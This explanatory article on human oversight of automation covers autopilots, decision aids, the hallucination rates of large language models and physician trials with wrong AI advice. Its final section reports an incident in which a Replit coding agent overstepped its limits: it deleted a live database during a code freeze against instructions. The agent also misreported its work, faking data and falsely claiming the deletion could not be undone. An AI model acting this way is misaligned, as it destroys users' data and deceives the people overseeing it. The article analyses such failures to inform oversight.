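In 2024, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation into crashes in fog and other poor visibility in which Tesla's self-driving feature failed to alert drivers to take over. In 2026 it upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis, which could lead to a recall of 3.2 million vehicles, according to AP's *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash* (2026).

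NHTSA opened another investigation in 2025 into 58 incidents in which Teslas reportedly broke traffic laws while using the technology. They included more than a dozen crashes and fires and nearly two dozen injuries. If the reports are right, the automation acted wrongly in many of these incidents, but the investigation is still open and NHTSA has made no finding.

Early accounts of a crash can be misleading. In June 2026, a Tesla Model 3 ran into a house in Katy, Texas, at high speed and killed a 76-year-old woman. The driver told police that the self-driving feature was on, but the following month the NTSB reported that he had overridden it by pressing the accelerator all the way down (Shepardson, 2026, *Tesla driver accelerated into house in fatal Texas crash, NTSB says*; AP). Without the car's data, the crash could have been counted as an actively wrong failure.

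### Why crash records can't supply the rates

As with aircraft, failures that people correct in time rarely get reported. If missed hazards cause more crashes than dropouts do, it may be because missed hazards are harder to catch or because they are more common.

Investigators also choose which crashes to examine. In the past decade, NHTSA has opened 46 special investigations of crashes involving Tesla's driver-assistance or self-driving technology. At least one person died in more than a dozen of those crashes. These cases can show how a failure unfolded, but they are not a representative sample of crashes, let alone of failures.

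Even complete crash records would need careful sorting. In both of the 2022 crashes, the automation was off at impact, because it had switched itself off on the ramp and the driver had taken over at the roadworks. A database that recorded only whether the system was on at impact would classify both as manual driving. Counting every crash within a few seconds of automated driving would include them, but would still not separate the dropout from the missed hazard.

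Manufacturers could overcount the failures that drivers catch if they counted every time a driver switched the automation off, because people switch it off for many reasons, including by accident. Drivers interviewed for *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements* said that a hand resting on the wheel will disengage Tesla's system if the car jerks the steering. One found it hard to show the car that their hands were on the wheel without disengaging the system. A log could record both kinds of disengagement as a driver catching a steering error.

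To estimate how often drivers catch each kind of failure, researchers would need to record ordinary trips as well as crashes, with video of the road and the driver alongside the car's own data. They could then identify failures from what the car did, whether or not the driver responded.

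## Laboratory experiments on missing and wrong advice

An autopilot acts on the aircraft directly, so its errors usually cause some physical movement. A decision aid only offers a diagnosis or recommendation, which changes nothing in the plant or the patient until a person acts on it. A wrong diagnosis also looks much like a right one on the screen.

In the 1968 experiment by Vreuls and colleagues, pilots missed far more failures when the autopilot went dead than when it drifted. The pattern is reversed for decision aids, where missing advice does some harm but wrong advice does more.

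### Omission and commission

An operator makes an omission error when they miss a pump failure because the aid showed nothing, and a commission error when they order a repair because the aid wrongly reported a leak.

The terms "omission" and "commission" describe what the person did, not how the machine failed. Missing advice tends to produce omissions and wrong advice tends to produce commissions, but not always. If an aid wrongly reports that all is well, its advice is wrong, but the resulting error is an omission.

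In the engine-gauge experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues, detection fell from 70 percent to under 40 percent. This is a clear case of omission, because people usually missed malfunctions that the automation did not flag.

### Advice that was gone and advice that was wrong

Wickens, Clegg and colleagues (2015), in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, directly compared missing advice with wrong advice. Participants ran a simulated environmental control process and had to diagnose its faults. Some had an aid that worked perfectly for several trials, so that they came to depend on it. The aid then failed unexpectedly for the first time, giving one group no advice and another group wrong advice. A control group had no aid.

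When the aid was right, people diagnosed faults faster, more accurately and with less workload. Missing and wrong advice both made all three worse. People took longer to reach a diagnosis when advice was missing, but wrong advice reduced accuracy much more than missing advice did.

Earlier comparisons of wrong and missing advice did not separate the type of error from how much people expected it. Here, both failures were unexpected and each was the first failure people had encountered, which makes the comparison fairer.

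Wickens and colleagues attributed the effect of missing advice to complacency and the effect of wrong advice to automation bias. That is plausible, but speed and accuracy can't show why a person accepted a wrong diagnosis. The person may never have looked at the data, or may have seen that the data contradicted the aid and trusted the aid anyway. To distinguish between these explanations, an experimenter has to record what people looked at before they decided.

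### Diagnosing faults in a simulated space capsule

Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, used a simulation of a space capsule's life-support system. The system normally ran by itself. When a part such as a valve or sensor broke, a master alarm came on, and the participant had to work out which of nine possible faults had occurred and order the right repair. Meanwhile, they had to record the carbon dioxide level every minute and click an icon whenever it appeared.

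The readings needed for a diagnosis were hidden. Participants had to click on a tank, flow meter or graph to see it for ten seconds, so the computer logged everything each person checked. For most faults, two to four readings were enough to confirm or refute the aid's diagnosis.

The first experiment had 56 engineering students, in four groups of 14. One group worked without an aid, and the other three had aids that gave a diagnosis. One aid did only that, another also listed the actions to take, and the third carried out those actions once the participant confirmed. The researchers told everyone with an aid that it was highly reliable but not perfect, and warned them to check its diagnoses before ordering a repair.

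The aid then diagnosed 18 faults correctly. On the next one it was wrong.

| Group | People who got the diagnosis wrong |
|---|---|
| No aid | 1 of 14 |
| Diagnosis only | 6 of 14 |
| Diagnosis and list of actions | 7 of 14 |
| Diagnosis, with actions carried out on confirmation | 5 of 14 |

The differences between the three aids were not significant. Of the 42 people with an aid, 18 followed the wrong diagnosis, while nearly everyone without an aid diagnosed the same fault correctly. The wrong advice must therefore have caused most of these errors.

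The same experiment allows a rough comparison with losing the aid altogether. In the final 40-minute block, everyone worked without an aid. The students who had been using aids diagnosed about as many faults correctly as they had at the start, and did so faster, presumably because of practice. However, the group whose aid had carried out the repairs got no better at keeping the oxygen level steady by hand, while the others improved. The return to manual work was planned and came after a break, so it was closer to an announced failure than to the sudden loss that Wickens and colleagues staged.

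An aid that is sometimes wrong can still reduce misdiagnoses overall. In the blocks with a working aid, the students got almost every diagnosis right, compared with about 91 percent in the group without one. If the aid were wrong about five faults in every 100, people using it would misdiagnose about two of the 100, assuming they followed 43 percent of its wrong diagnoses and got everything else right. People working alone would misdiagnose about nine. On those assumptions, the aid would cause more misdiagnoses than it prevented only if it were wrong more than about a fifth of the time, and at that error rate its users would probably check it more carefully. However, an unaided person would usually have avoided the errors that remain.

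### People who looked at the evidence and missed it

According to the logs, 11 of the 18 people who followed the wrong diagnosis had opened every reading they needed to see that the aid was wrong. Only the other seven appear to have stopped checking.

The time people spent on each reading was a better sign of whether they had caught the error than the number of checks they made. People who caught it spent much longer than usual on each reading, as if something had made them stop and think. People who missed it spent about as long as they had when the aid was right. They still made the checks they had learned, but apparently didn't take in the results.

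Manzey and colleagues tested this in a second experiment, with 88 engineering students and only the most automated aid. The simulation stopped as soon as a participant had accepted or rejected the final wrong diagnosis, and the participant then had to say what they had checked and what the readings were.

Eleven people followed the wrong diagnosis, and six of them had not checked everything. Of the five who had, four could not correctly report what they had seen. Three of these four said that the nitrogen flow was normal, as the aid's diagnosis implied, when it was much lower. Only one person knew about the contradiction and followed the aid anyway, and he could not clearly explain why. Of the 77 people who rejected the diagnosis, only four failed to recall all the necessary readings.

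All of these people showed automation bias in the narrow sense of following advice without using evidence that contradicts it. But they failed to use the evidence in three different ways, and knowingly overruling it seems to be the rarest. Across the two experiments, 16 of the 29 people who followed wrong advice had looked at everything they needed, so a procedure that requires users to open the relevant data would not have stopped them.

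People took the recall test after accepting a diagnosis, so some may have read the flow correctly and then misremembered it to fit that diagnosis. The timing data from the first experiment make inattention the more likely explanation, but four people is a small sample.

### One earlier failure

The second experiment also varied the diagnoses people saw before the final wrong one. Half of the people saw a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. Within each half, some saw five correct diagnoses before the final wrong one, and others saw 20.

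| Earlier experience | Followed the final wrong diagnosis after 5 correct ones | After 20 correct ones | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No earlier failure | 6 of 22 | 3 of 22 | 9 of 44 |
| One earlier failure | 0 of 22 | 2 of 22 | 2 of 44 |

A single earlier failure cut the error rate from about 20 percent to under 5 percent. All the participants had heard in training that the aid could be wrong, so they learned something from experience that they had not learned from the warning. The drivers on the Volvo track had likewise learned in class that the car would not detect objects in the road, and some still waited for it to brake.

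After the early failure, people's trust in the aid fell sharply and took roughly 20 correct diagnoses to recover. Even after their trust recovered, they kept checking the aid's diagnoses. They opened about 97 percent of the necessary readings for the rest of the session, compared with 92 percent among people who had not seen the aid fail.

A longer run of correct advice did not make people more likely to follow the wrong diagnosis. They followed it less often, although the difference was not significant. This is some evidence against the idea that complacency builds steadily with every success, but two hours is a short time for a habit to form. Manzey and colleagues acknowledge that such effects usually develop over months or years.

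The share of people who followed wrong advice varied widely between experiments. With the same type of aid and no earlier failure, 36 percent followed the wrong diagnosis in the first experiment and 20 percent in the second. Two earlier studies from the same research group had found 21 and 75 percent. These experiments are good evidence that wrong advice misleads people who would have managed without it, but they are a poor guide to how often this would happen in a given workplace.

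### Do professionals do better?

Manzey's participants were students who had learned the task in the previous few days. Licensed operators know their plant far better, work in crews, and may be less easily misled by wrong advice.

The argument over professionals has mostly concerned a broader prediction, the lumberjack effect, which holds that the more of a task automation takes over, the more it helps while it works and the more performance suffers when it fails. The name comes from an analogy in Wickens's talk *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction* (2021), in which a taller tree falls with a bigger crash. A 2014 meta-analysis of 18 studies supported the prediction, but hardly any of the studies had tested real operators in realistic settings.

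Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, looked for the lumberjack effect among licensed nuclear crews in a full-scale control-room simulator. The crews carried out realistic procedures by hand or with one of three degrees of automation. More automation did not measurably worsen their handling of failures. Their situation awareness (their grasp of what was happening in the plant) rose with automation, although the effect predicts that it should fall.

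Several of the researchers behind the meta-analysis, including Wickens and Onnasch, objected in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. They pointed out that a valve in the plant had failed but the procedure system had not, and a working aid might well help a crew deal with a failed valve. They also argued that eight crews were too few to establish that there was no effect, and that the study had no measure of routine performance to compare with performance after a failure. The test of situation awareness asked crews which plant readings were important, which doesn't show whether they knew the plant's actual state, such as whether a valve was open.

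The operators' own ratings did not match their performance. As automation increased, they reported more difficulty staying on top of the process, as the lumberjack effect predicts. Wickens and colleagues thought that Jamieson and Skraaning had given these ratings too little weight.

Endsley agreed with most of these criticisms but not the one about the valve, since many real automation failures begin in the underlying equipment. She added that every scenario involved a valve stuck open, so the crews could hardly have been surprised after the first one. They also answered the awareness questions at the end, when they might already have worked out what had happened. And they were following a checklist with no other task competing for their attention, conditions in which she would least expect automation to cause trouble.

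Jamieson and Skraaning (2018), in *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, reanalysed four simulator experiments from the nuclear industry. In one, automation brought a plant from a cold start to half power while operators stood by to help when something failed. The researchers searched the records for moments when operators had lost track of the process, flagged 17 probable cases for expert review, and concluded that the expected harm was absent. In another, automated procedures made routine work more efficient and had no effect on performance after a failure, but the participants were mostly engineers who worked alone. Jamieson and Skraaning also defended their awareness test by arguing that it had detected differences between scenarios in other experiments.

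There is good reason to be wary of applying laboratory figures to a control room. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning go further and question why design guidance still relies on a model whose predictive value is in doubt. But the nuclear study can't show whether professionals resist wrong advice, because the crews never received any. A 2001 experiment by Sarter and Schroeder is more useful on that question.

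In a simulator study summarised by Manzey and colleagues, Sarter and Schroeder tested airline pilots with an aid for dealing with ice on the aircraft. When the aid was right, pilots made many more correct decisions than they did without it. When it was wrong, they did worse than without it, mainly because they followed its advice even though they could feel the aircraft behaving in a way that contradicted it. The harm was greater when the aid recommended a response as well as identifying the type of icing.

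In a 2005 study, Metzger and Parasuraman gave 20 experienced air traffic controllers an aid that detected conflicts between aircraft. The controllers did better with a reliable aid than without one. They tended to do worse with an unreliable aid than with no aid, but this difference was well short of statistical significance.

So expertise does not seem to protect people from wrong advice, although the evidence comes from very few studies. It is less settled whether professionals also perform worse when automation takes over more of the work and then fails. In *Operator Performance in Highly Automated Nuclear Plants*, Skraaning (2024) described a small reactor simulator for testing operators one at a time on harder cases, such as automatic systems that work against each other. Experiments of that kind would come closer to answering this question.

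### Why the ranking turns round

The flight and laboratory results are consistent, because the effects of automation stopping and of automation being wrong depend on which one looks different from normal operation in each setting.

| Type of automation | If it stops | If it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Autopilot | The aircraft flies on much as before until something disturbs it | The aircraft usually starts to move |
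| Aid that diagnoses a fault after an alarm | No diagnosis appears, so the user has to find one | A normal-looking diagnosis appears |
| Aid that is itself the alarm | Nothing appears, just as when all is well | An alarm sounds with nothing behind it |

In the second row, missing advice is the easier failure to notice, because the user needs an answer and doesn't get one. They know they now have to do the identification themselves. This takes time, which fits the slower diagnoses that Wickens and colleagues found. Wrong advice gives the user an answer, so they have a reason to stop looking.

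The third row shows that "wrong is worse than gone" is not a general rule. In Manzey's simulation, the master alarm reported every fault whether or not the aid had diagnosed it correctly, so participants didn't need the aid to know that something had broken. In the engine-gauge experiment, people relied on the automation to alert them to malfunctions. The tasks were so different that the rate of missed malfunctions can't be compared directly with the error rates in Manzey's experiments, but missing advice can do a great deal of damage when it leaves a person unaware that anything is wrong.

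The experiments also differed in what they measured, as Vreuls and colleagues timed how long pilots took to notice that the autopilot had failed, while Wickens and colleagues measured whether people reached the right diagnosis. The movement caused by a drifting autopilot helps pilots notice the failure, whereas wrong advice makes the right diagnosis harder to reach and removes any reason to suspect that the aid has failed. The closest flight equivalent is the false attitude indicator in the Beringer and Harris study, which pilots took almost a minute to identify.

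Wickens and colleagues recommended that a decision aid show when it is less confident, as it should be in uncertain conditions. That would give people a reason to spend longer on a reading, as those who caught the error in Manzey's first experiment did. The display helps only if the aid's confidence falls as its errors become more likely. If the aid is wrong but shows high confidence, users have one more reason to accept its answer.

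People can also discover from its effects that advice was wrong, but usually only after they have acted on it. In the space-capsule simulation, a repair took 60 seconds, and if it was the wrong one, the warning light stayed red. The participant then had to keep the system stable by hand and try again. This caused a delay of a minute or two, and every repair in the simulator could be repeated. A surgeon who cuts in the wrong place on an aid's advice also learns of the error afterward, but can do much less to correct it.

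## Experiments on confident wrong answers from AI

People use large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, as decision aids when they ask them for a diagnosis or about a point of law. Manzey's participants could check their aid against a few readings, but a chatbot will answer questions on almost anything, often with nothing alongside the answer to check it against.

The argument that its errors defeat human takeover runs in five steps:

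1. A supervisor steps in only when something prompts them, such as an alarm, a visible effect or a rule that they must check.
2. A model's wrong answer can be as fluent, detailed and assured as a right one.
3. The answer itself may therefore give the supervisor no prompt.
4. An answer changes nothing until someone acts on it, so there is no early effect to notice either.
5. The error therefore gets through unless the supervisor already knows better or checks without a prompt.

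A confident wrong answer from an AI model begins like a silent failure. The model has reliable knowledge of common diseases but not of rare ones, and its output looks the same for both. Similarly, the GPS receiver on the Royal Majesty kept producing positions in the usual format after it lost its satellites. But the AI's user receives a definite recommendation, which is more like the output of an actively wrong system.

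The resemblance to MCAS is weak. Wrong advice doesn't push back against the person correcting it, and a user who spots the error can simply ignore the answer. Most of the difficulty lies in spotting it. (An AI agent that edits files or sends email is a different matter, because it acts as well as advises.)

Many of these tasks have no set deadline, so a user with a free afternoon has far more time than a pilot at 450 feet. But the user still needs a reason to check the answer, and the time runs out once the doctor prescribes the drug or the lawyer files the brief. The user chooses that moment without knowing that it is the last chance to catch the error.

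### Calibration and abstention

A model could give users the missing cue to check its answers by stating confidence that matches its accuracy. If a well-calibrated model is 80 percent confident in each of 100 answers, about 80 of them are right.

Researchers often measure the mismatch between a model's confidence and its accuracy as expected calibration error. They sort answers into groups by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighting each by the size of its group. Suppose a model gives 50 answers at 90 percent confidence and gets 35 right, then gives 50 at 60 percent confidence and gets 30 right. The gaps are 20 points and zero, so the calibration error is 10 points.

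Good calibration alone won't expose errors. A model that is right 70 percent of the time and reports 70 percent confidence in every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help the user pick out the wrong answers. To be useful for this, confidence has to be lower on wrong answers than on right ones, a property called discrimination.

A model can also abstain, meaning that it declines to answer when its confidence is too low. How low is too low depends on what a wrong answer costs. If a right answer earns one point, a wrong one loses *k* points and an abstention scores zero, answering pays on average only when

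chance of being right > *k* / (1 + *k*)

If a wrong answer loses as many points as a right one earns, the model should answer whenever it is more than 50 percent likely to be right. If a wrong answer loses nine times as many, the threshold rises to 90 percent. Most AI tests take no points off for wrong answers, so any guess is worth making. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, follow earlier research in blaming such tests for encouraging models to guess.

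An abstention turns a silent failure into an announced one. The user gets no answer but knows to find it some other way. They are then in a similar position to the people in the experiment by Wickens and colleagues whose aid gave no advice. Those people were slower but more accurate than the people who got wrong advice.

### How often current models guess

AA-Omniscience is a test of factual knowledge run by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. Jackson and colleagues built it from 6,000 questions with short, exact answers, in fields such as law, health and software engineering. The models have no search tools and are instructed to answer only if confident, because abstaining is better than answering wrongly. Another model grades each response as correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted.

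The test's "hallucination rate" has a narrow definition:

hallucination rate = incorrect / (incorrect + partly correct + not attempted)

This rate is the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model failed to get right, including those it answered partly or declined to answer. People can easily mistake it for the share of all answers that are wrong, which is usually much lower.

In October 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) released version 1.1, which removed questions that had become too easy, so its scores aren't directly comparable with older ones. The company reported these rates for version 1.1:

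- 59 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort, in Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026);
- 50 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4 percent for Gemini 4 Argon, also at high effort, in Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026).

("Effort" is a setting for how much reasoning a model does before it answers.)

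When GPT-6.2 Astra did not answer a question correctly, it gave a wrong answer more often than not, even though it was told to abstain when unsure. This supports step 2 of the argument for some leading models. The two Gemini models show that models can avoid guessing this often.

To judge a particular answer, a user also needs to know how often the model is right. Artificial Analysis publishes accuracy and a net score, which is the percentage correct minus the percentage incorrect. These figures and the hallucination rate are enough to estimate a model's results over 100 questions. The Claude Fable 5.2 figures come from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*.

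| Model and effort | Right | Wrong | Partly right or no answer | Hallucination rate | Chance that a definite answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon, high | 48 | 2 | 50 | 4% | 1 in 25 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high | 58 | 5 | 37 | 11% | 1 in 14 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum | 65 | 17 | 17 | 50% | 1 in 5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2, maximum | 79 | 12 | 9 | About 57% | 1 in 8 |

(The published scores are rounded, so these counts are approximate and don't always add up to 100.)

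Claude Fable 5.2 has the best accuracy and net score of any model on the test, but its hallucination rate is slightly higher than Claude Opus 5.5's. As a model answers more questions correctly, the remaining questions are fewer and presumably harder. The measure also makes models with little knowledge look better than they are. A model that declined every question would have a rate of zero, and LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has one of the lowest rates, at 8 percent.

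On 100 questions, Fable gives about 31 more right answers than Argon and ten more wrong ones. Fable is the better choice unless a wrong answer does more than about three times as much harm as a right one does good. Argon's users must handle the roughly half of the questions it openly leaves unanswered and catch two unflagged errors among the rest, while Fable's users have at most nine unanswered questions to handle but twelve unflagged errors to catch.

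The questions are difficult by design, and in ordinary use a model can often look things up, so these rates don't show how often models err in everyday use. The rate also depends on the setting. Gemini 4 Carbon, for example, scores 4 percent at medium effort. The term "hallucination rate" also clearly covers different measures. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI changed its own figure for GPT-6 Astra from 4.2 to 2 percent on the day it launched the model, while Artificial Analysis puts the same model at 50 percent.

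Models have improved a lot on this test. In November 2025, only three of the 36 models tested gave more right answers than wrong ones. GPT-5 at high effort got 39 percent right and, by the same arithmetic, about 49 percent wrong. Claude Fable 5.2 now gives more than six right answers for every wrong one on a harder set of questions.

### What readers can tell from an answer

A guess does less damage if the reader can tell that it is a guess. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues tested whether people can do this in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024). Each of the 301 participants saw 40 questions with a model's answers, most of which came with an explanation, and estimated the chance that each answer was right.

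The researchers compared these estimates with the model's internal confidence, the probability it assigns to its own answer, which users don't normally see. The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, which are all old now.

Discrimination is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing would score 50 percent. The models' internal confidence scored about 75 to 78 percent. People who read the models' ordinary explanations scored only 59 to 60 percent.

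The evidence therefore supports step 3 fairly well for these readers. The text gave them only a weak cue, while the model had a better internal signal that the text did not include.

People also tended to overestimate the models' accuracy. The choice of questions may partly explain this. The researchers picked questions to cover the whole range of model confidence, so the models got only 50 to 63 percent right. Someone who expected a chatbot's usual performance would therefore look overconfident. But the choice of questions wouldn't explain why people struggled to tell right answers from wrong ones.

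In a second set of experiments, Steyvers and colleagues varied the length of the explanations. The long ones had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones 24 to 34. Some readers saw only the answer and a phrase about how sure the model was. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their discrimination was 54 percent with long explanations and 57 percent with none, not a meaningful difference. People who read a long explanation to check an answer may therefore only become more convinced of it.

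The researchers offered two possible reasons why the explanations sounded surer than the models' internal confidence warranted. One is that developers train models on people's preferences, and people like detailed answers. The other is that a model, once committed to an answer, may produce whatever text best fits it. There is little direct evidence for either reason.

### Doctors who received deliberately wrong advice

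Most of those readers knew little about the topics. Trained professionals might do better, and NEJM Clinician, a medical publication, describes a randomised trial of 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. Each worked through six fictitious cases and could consult ChatGPT (GPT-4o). The researchers gave one group error-free suggestions and inserted clinically significant errors into the other group's.

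About 70 percent of the participants in both groups consulted the model. The group given flawed advice scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning. According to a newsletter by Patel, the comparison group scored 84.9 percent and the other group scored about 14 points lower. The gap for the top-choice diagnosis was 18.3 points.

Patel presents this as the harm done by exposure to AI, but both groups had AI advice. According to its abstract, the trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, aimed to compare erroneous recommendations with error-free ones. Some of the 14-point difference may therefore come from good advice raising one group's scores. Manzey's first experiment included a group with no aid, so it could show that wrong advice was worse than none, which this trial can't.

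The difference appeared even though these physicians had 20 hours of training and were free to ignore the model. The effect was probably larger than average among those who used it. If the 30 percent who didn't consult the model were unaffected, the gap among the others would be about 20 points.

An earlier randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues comes closer to providing the missing comparison. *AI Consilium* (2026), which summarises research on doctors and AI, reports that systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate in the study, and that visual explanations did not remove the effect.

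Experiments with planted errors show what happens when AI advice is wrong, but not how often that occurs. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which pathologists worked with and without an AI system that reads tissue images and made only its own errors. Accuracy got worse after AI assistance in 32 observations, or 0.6 percent. Only 12, or 0.2 percent, met the strict definition of harm from adopting a wrong AI result.

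That is reassuring about the system, but it is weak evidence about how well pathologists resist wrong advice, because the 0.2 percent is a share of all observations, including those in which the AI was right. Pathologists adopted about 20 percent of the AI's errors if it was wrong in 1 percent of cases, but only about 4 percent of them if it was wrong in 5 percent of cases.

Trials without planted errors often find that AI helps. In a 2026 randomised trial by Everett and colleagues, doctors diagnosed better with AI than with conventional resources, whether they saw its opinion before or after forming their own. But in an earlier trial by Goh and colleagues, access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 did well on its own. Those doctors apparently failed to use a good deal of correct advice.

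The models of late 2026 are far ahead of GPT-4o and make fewer errors, which should reduce the total harm. But making fewer errors doesn't make each one easier to notice, and it gives users fewer failures to learn from. A single early failure made Manzey's participants much harder to mislead, so some users of a very reliable model may miss the most useful part of their training, which is seeing the model fail.

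### When users can check the sources

Many people regard checking an AI's answer as the obvious remedy, and Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) made checking part of the task in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*. They built CORA, which searches medical guidelines, textbooks and case reports, then answers a question and cites its sources. In this study it ran on Llama-4 Scout, which is also now well behind the best models.

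Forty-six physicians in dermatology answered 16 questions each, for 736 decisions in total. They first answered alone. They then saw CORA's answer and its sources, judged whether each source supported it, and could change their own answer.

Accuracy rose from 70.8 percent to 82.6 percent. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong. Of the 46 physicians, 37 improved and one got worse.

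The benefit and the harm both depended on how the sources looked to the physician.

| Situation | At least one source seemed to support CORA | No source seemed to support CORA |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, CORA right: physician switched to the right answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Physician right, CORA wrong: physician kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

When physicians checked CORA's sources and didn't think the sources supported its wrong answer, they almost always kept their own answer. It was also reasonable to rely on apparent support. On questions that three physicians rated, CORA was right 92.9 percent of the time when most of them found a supporting source and 65.8 percent of the time when most did not.

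Physicians gave up a right answer in 15 of the 23 cases where the wrong answer came with a citation that seemed to support it. The citation misled them much as the missing flag did in the earlier example of partial warnings.

Chanda and colleagues did not assign the supporting citations at random, so they can't show that the citations caused the switching. The questions with supporting citations may have been harder, or physicians who already found CORA's answer convincing may have judged its sources more generously. With only 23 cases, the true rate at which physicians keep a right answer in this situation could plausibly be from 17 to 53 percent.

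The same results bear on the objection that users may distrust AI. These physicians didn't defer to CORA blindly. When CORA was wrong and they had been right, they kept their own answer 65 percent of the time. But when CORA was right and they had been wrong, they switched only 64 percent of the time. General wariness makes people reject good advice along with bad. To tell the two apart, they need a signal that varies from answer to answer.

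Users may also need knowledge of their own. In multiple-choice experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, participants went along with the model in 82 percent of their answers. When they departed from it, they were right 33 percent of the time and the model 39 percent, so overriding the model made their accuracy slightly worse.

### What stated doubt gains and what it costs

Wording such as "I'm not sure" gives readers a cue that can vary from one answer to the next. In their second set of experiments, Steyvers and colleagues had models begin explanations with a phrase indicating that they were not sure, somewhat sure or sure. As one would hope, readers had less confidence in an answer when the wording was less certain.

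At first the wording had nothing to do with how confident the model really was. The researchers then kept only the responses in which the two happened to match, for example where a reader had seen "not sure" on an answer with low internal confidence. In these cases, readers' calibration and discrimination were both clearly better than with ordinary explanations. (It was a simulation, in that nobody used a system that hedged at the right moments throughout.)

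Yet readers' accuracy did not improve on the multiple-choice questions, where they also had to choose an answer themselves. The hedge helped them spot unreliable answers, but they didn't know what to replace them with. A hedge is probably more useful to a doctor who can order another test than to someone answering a trivia question alone, but this experiment didn't test that.

Hedging lowers confidence in right answers as well as wrong ones. The CORA figures allow a rough estimate of what would have happened if the physicians had treated all of CORA's answers as they treated the ones with no apparent support.

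| | What happened | With doubt about every answer |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers corrected on CORA's advice (out of 171) | 110 | About 58 |
| Right answers given up on CORA's wrong advice (out of 48) | 17 | About 4 |

If the physicians had doubted everything the AI told them, they would have avoided about 13 harmful changes but lost about 52 useful ones. This estimate assumes that the lack of support caused their caution, which the study can't establish, but doubting everything would plausibly do more harm than good with any system that is right much more often than wrong. A standing notice that "AI can make mistakes" encourages this kind of doubt. It could easily do net harm if users took it seriously, and it would have no effect if they ignored it.

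Expressing doubt selectively has less of a downside, but only to the extent that the model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. When Steyvers and colleagues compared right answers with wrong ones, the models' internal confidence was higher for the wrong answer more than a fifth of the time. A model that hedged based on this confidence would hedge on many right answers and fail to hedge on some wrong ones.

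*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a 2026 trial that randomised 72 AI-trained physicians, who each assessed six cases alongside a model's recommendations. According to the registry entry on Decentrialz, the intervention combines the model's baseline accuracy with a colour-coded confidence signal for each case. The baseline accuracy applies equally to every answer, while the confidence signal can prompt doubt about particular ones. Because the physicians get both together, the trial can't separate their effects.

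Judging any such signal requires measuring both how much wrong advice doctors stop following and how much right advice they start to reject. Overall accuracy can hide a bad trade-off between the two. A colour indicating high confidence in a wrong answer could also mislead a doctor, just as an apparently supportive citation did.

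## Records of AI agents in use

An AI agent is a model that carries out multi-step tasks with tools such as a code editor or an email account. Because it takes actions itself, it may have sent an email before anyone checks it.

Agents fail in ways that roughly match the three kinds of automation failure:

- An agent can stop and ask, for example because it lacks a password. This is an announced failure, though often a mild one, since the agent may only need a decision.
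- It can leave work undone but report that it has finished. This is a silent failure with a false signal on top, much as the mismatched computers on Flight 401's aircraft could have left "ALT" lit after altitude hold dropped out.
- It can carry out a wrong action, such as deleting the wrong folder. This is an actively wrong failure.

### The Replit database deletion

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was testing an AI agent from Replit, a service that builds and runs software from plain-English instructions. According to Fortune (2025), the agent deleted data on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies from a live database. This happened during a "code and action freeze", which was meant to prevent changes to live systems. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) adds that Lemkin had told the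 agent not to change code without permission, and that it also faked data.

The deletion was an actively wrong failure that left almost no time for a person to intervene. A database command can finish before a person has read it, so unless the agent asks first, the supervisor can find out only from the effects. The freeze did not block the command, whatever form it took. California Insider's *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It* reports that Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and wrote that it "should never be possible". An agent without access to the live database can't delete it, even if it ignores its instructions.

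The agent then wrongly told Lemkin that he could not undo the deletion. The Stack reported that he seemed to believe this, although Replit's documentation described a rollback feature that also covered database changes. Jack Vanlightly writes on his blog that Lemkin tried the rollback anyway and got his data back. California Insider describes the changes as impossible to roll back, but also quotes Masad as saying that the company had backups, so the data was probably recoverable all along.

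The agent's false statement that the data could not be restored could have done more lasting harm than the deletion. Lemkin already knew about the deletion and only had to reverse it. If he had believed the agent and given up, he would have lost recoverable data.

News accounts also quote the agent's explanation that it had made "a catastrophic error in judgment". This is weak evidence about the cause, because a language model will produce a plausible explanation when someone asks for one, and this model had just made a false statement about the rollback. Most of the other details come from Lemkin's posts and Masad's replies. One famous incident also can't show how often agents do this.

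### How often people interrupt and agents ask

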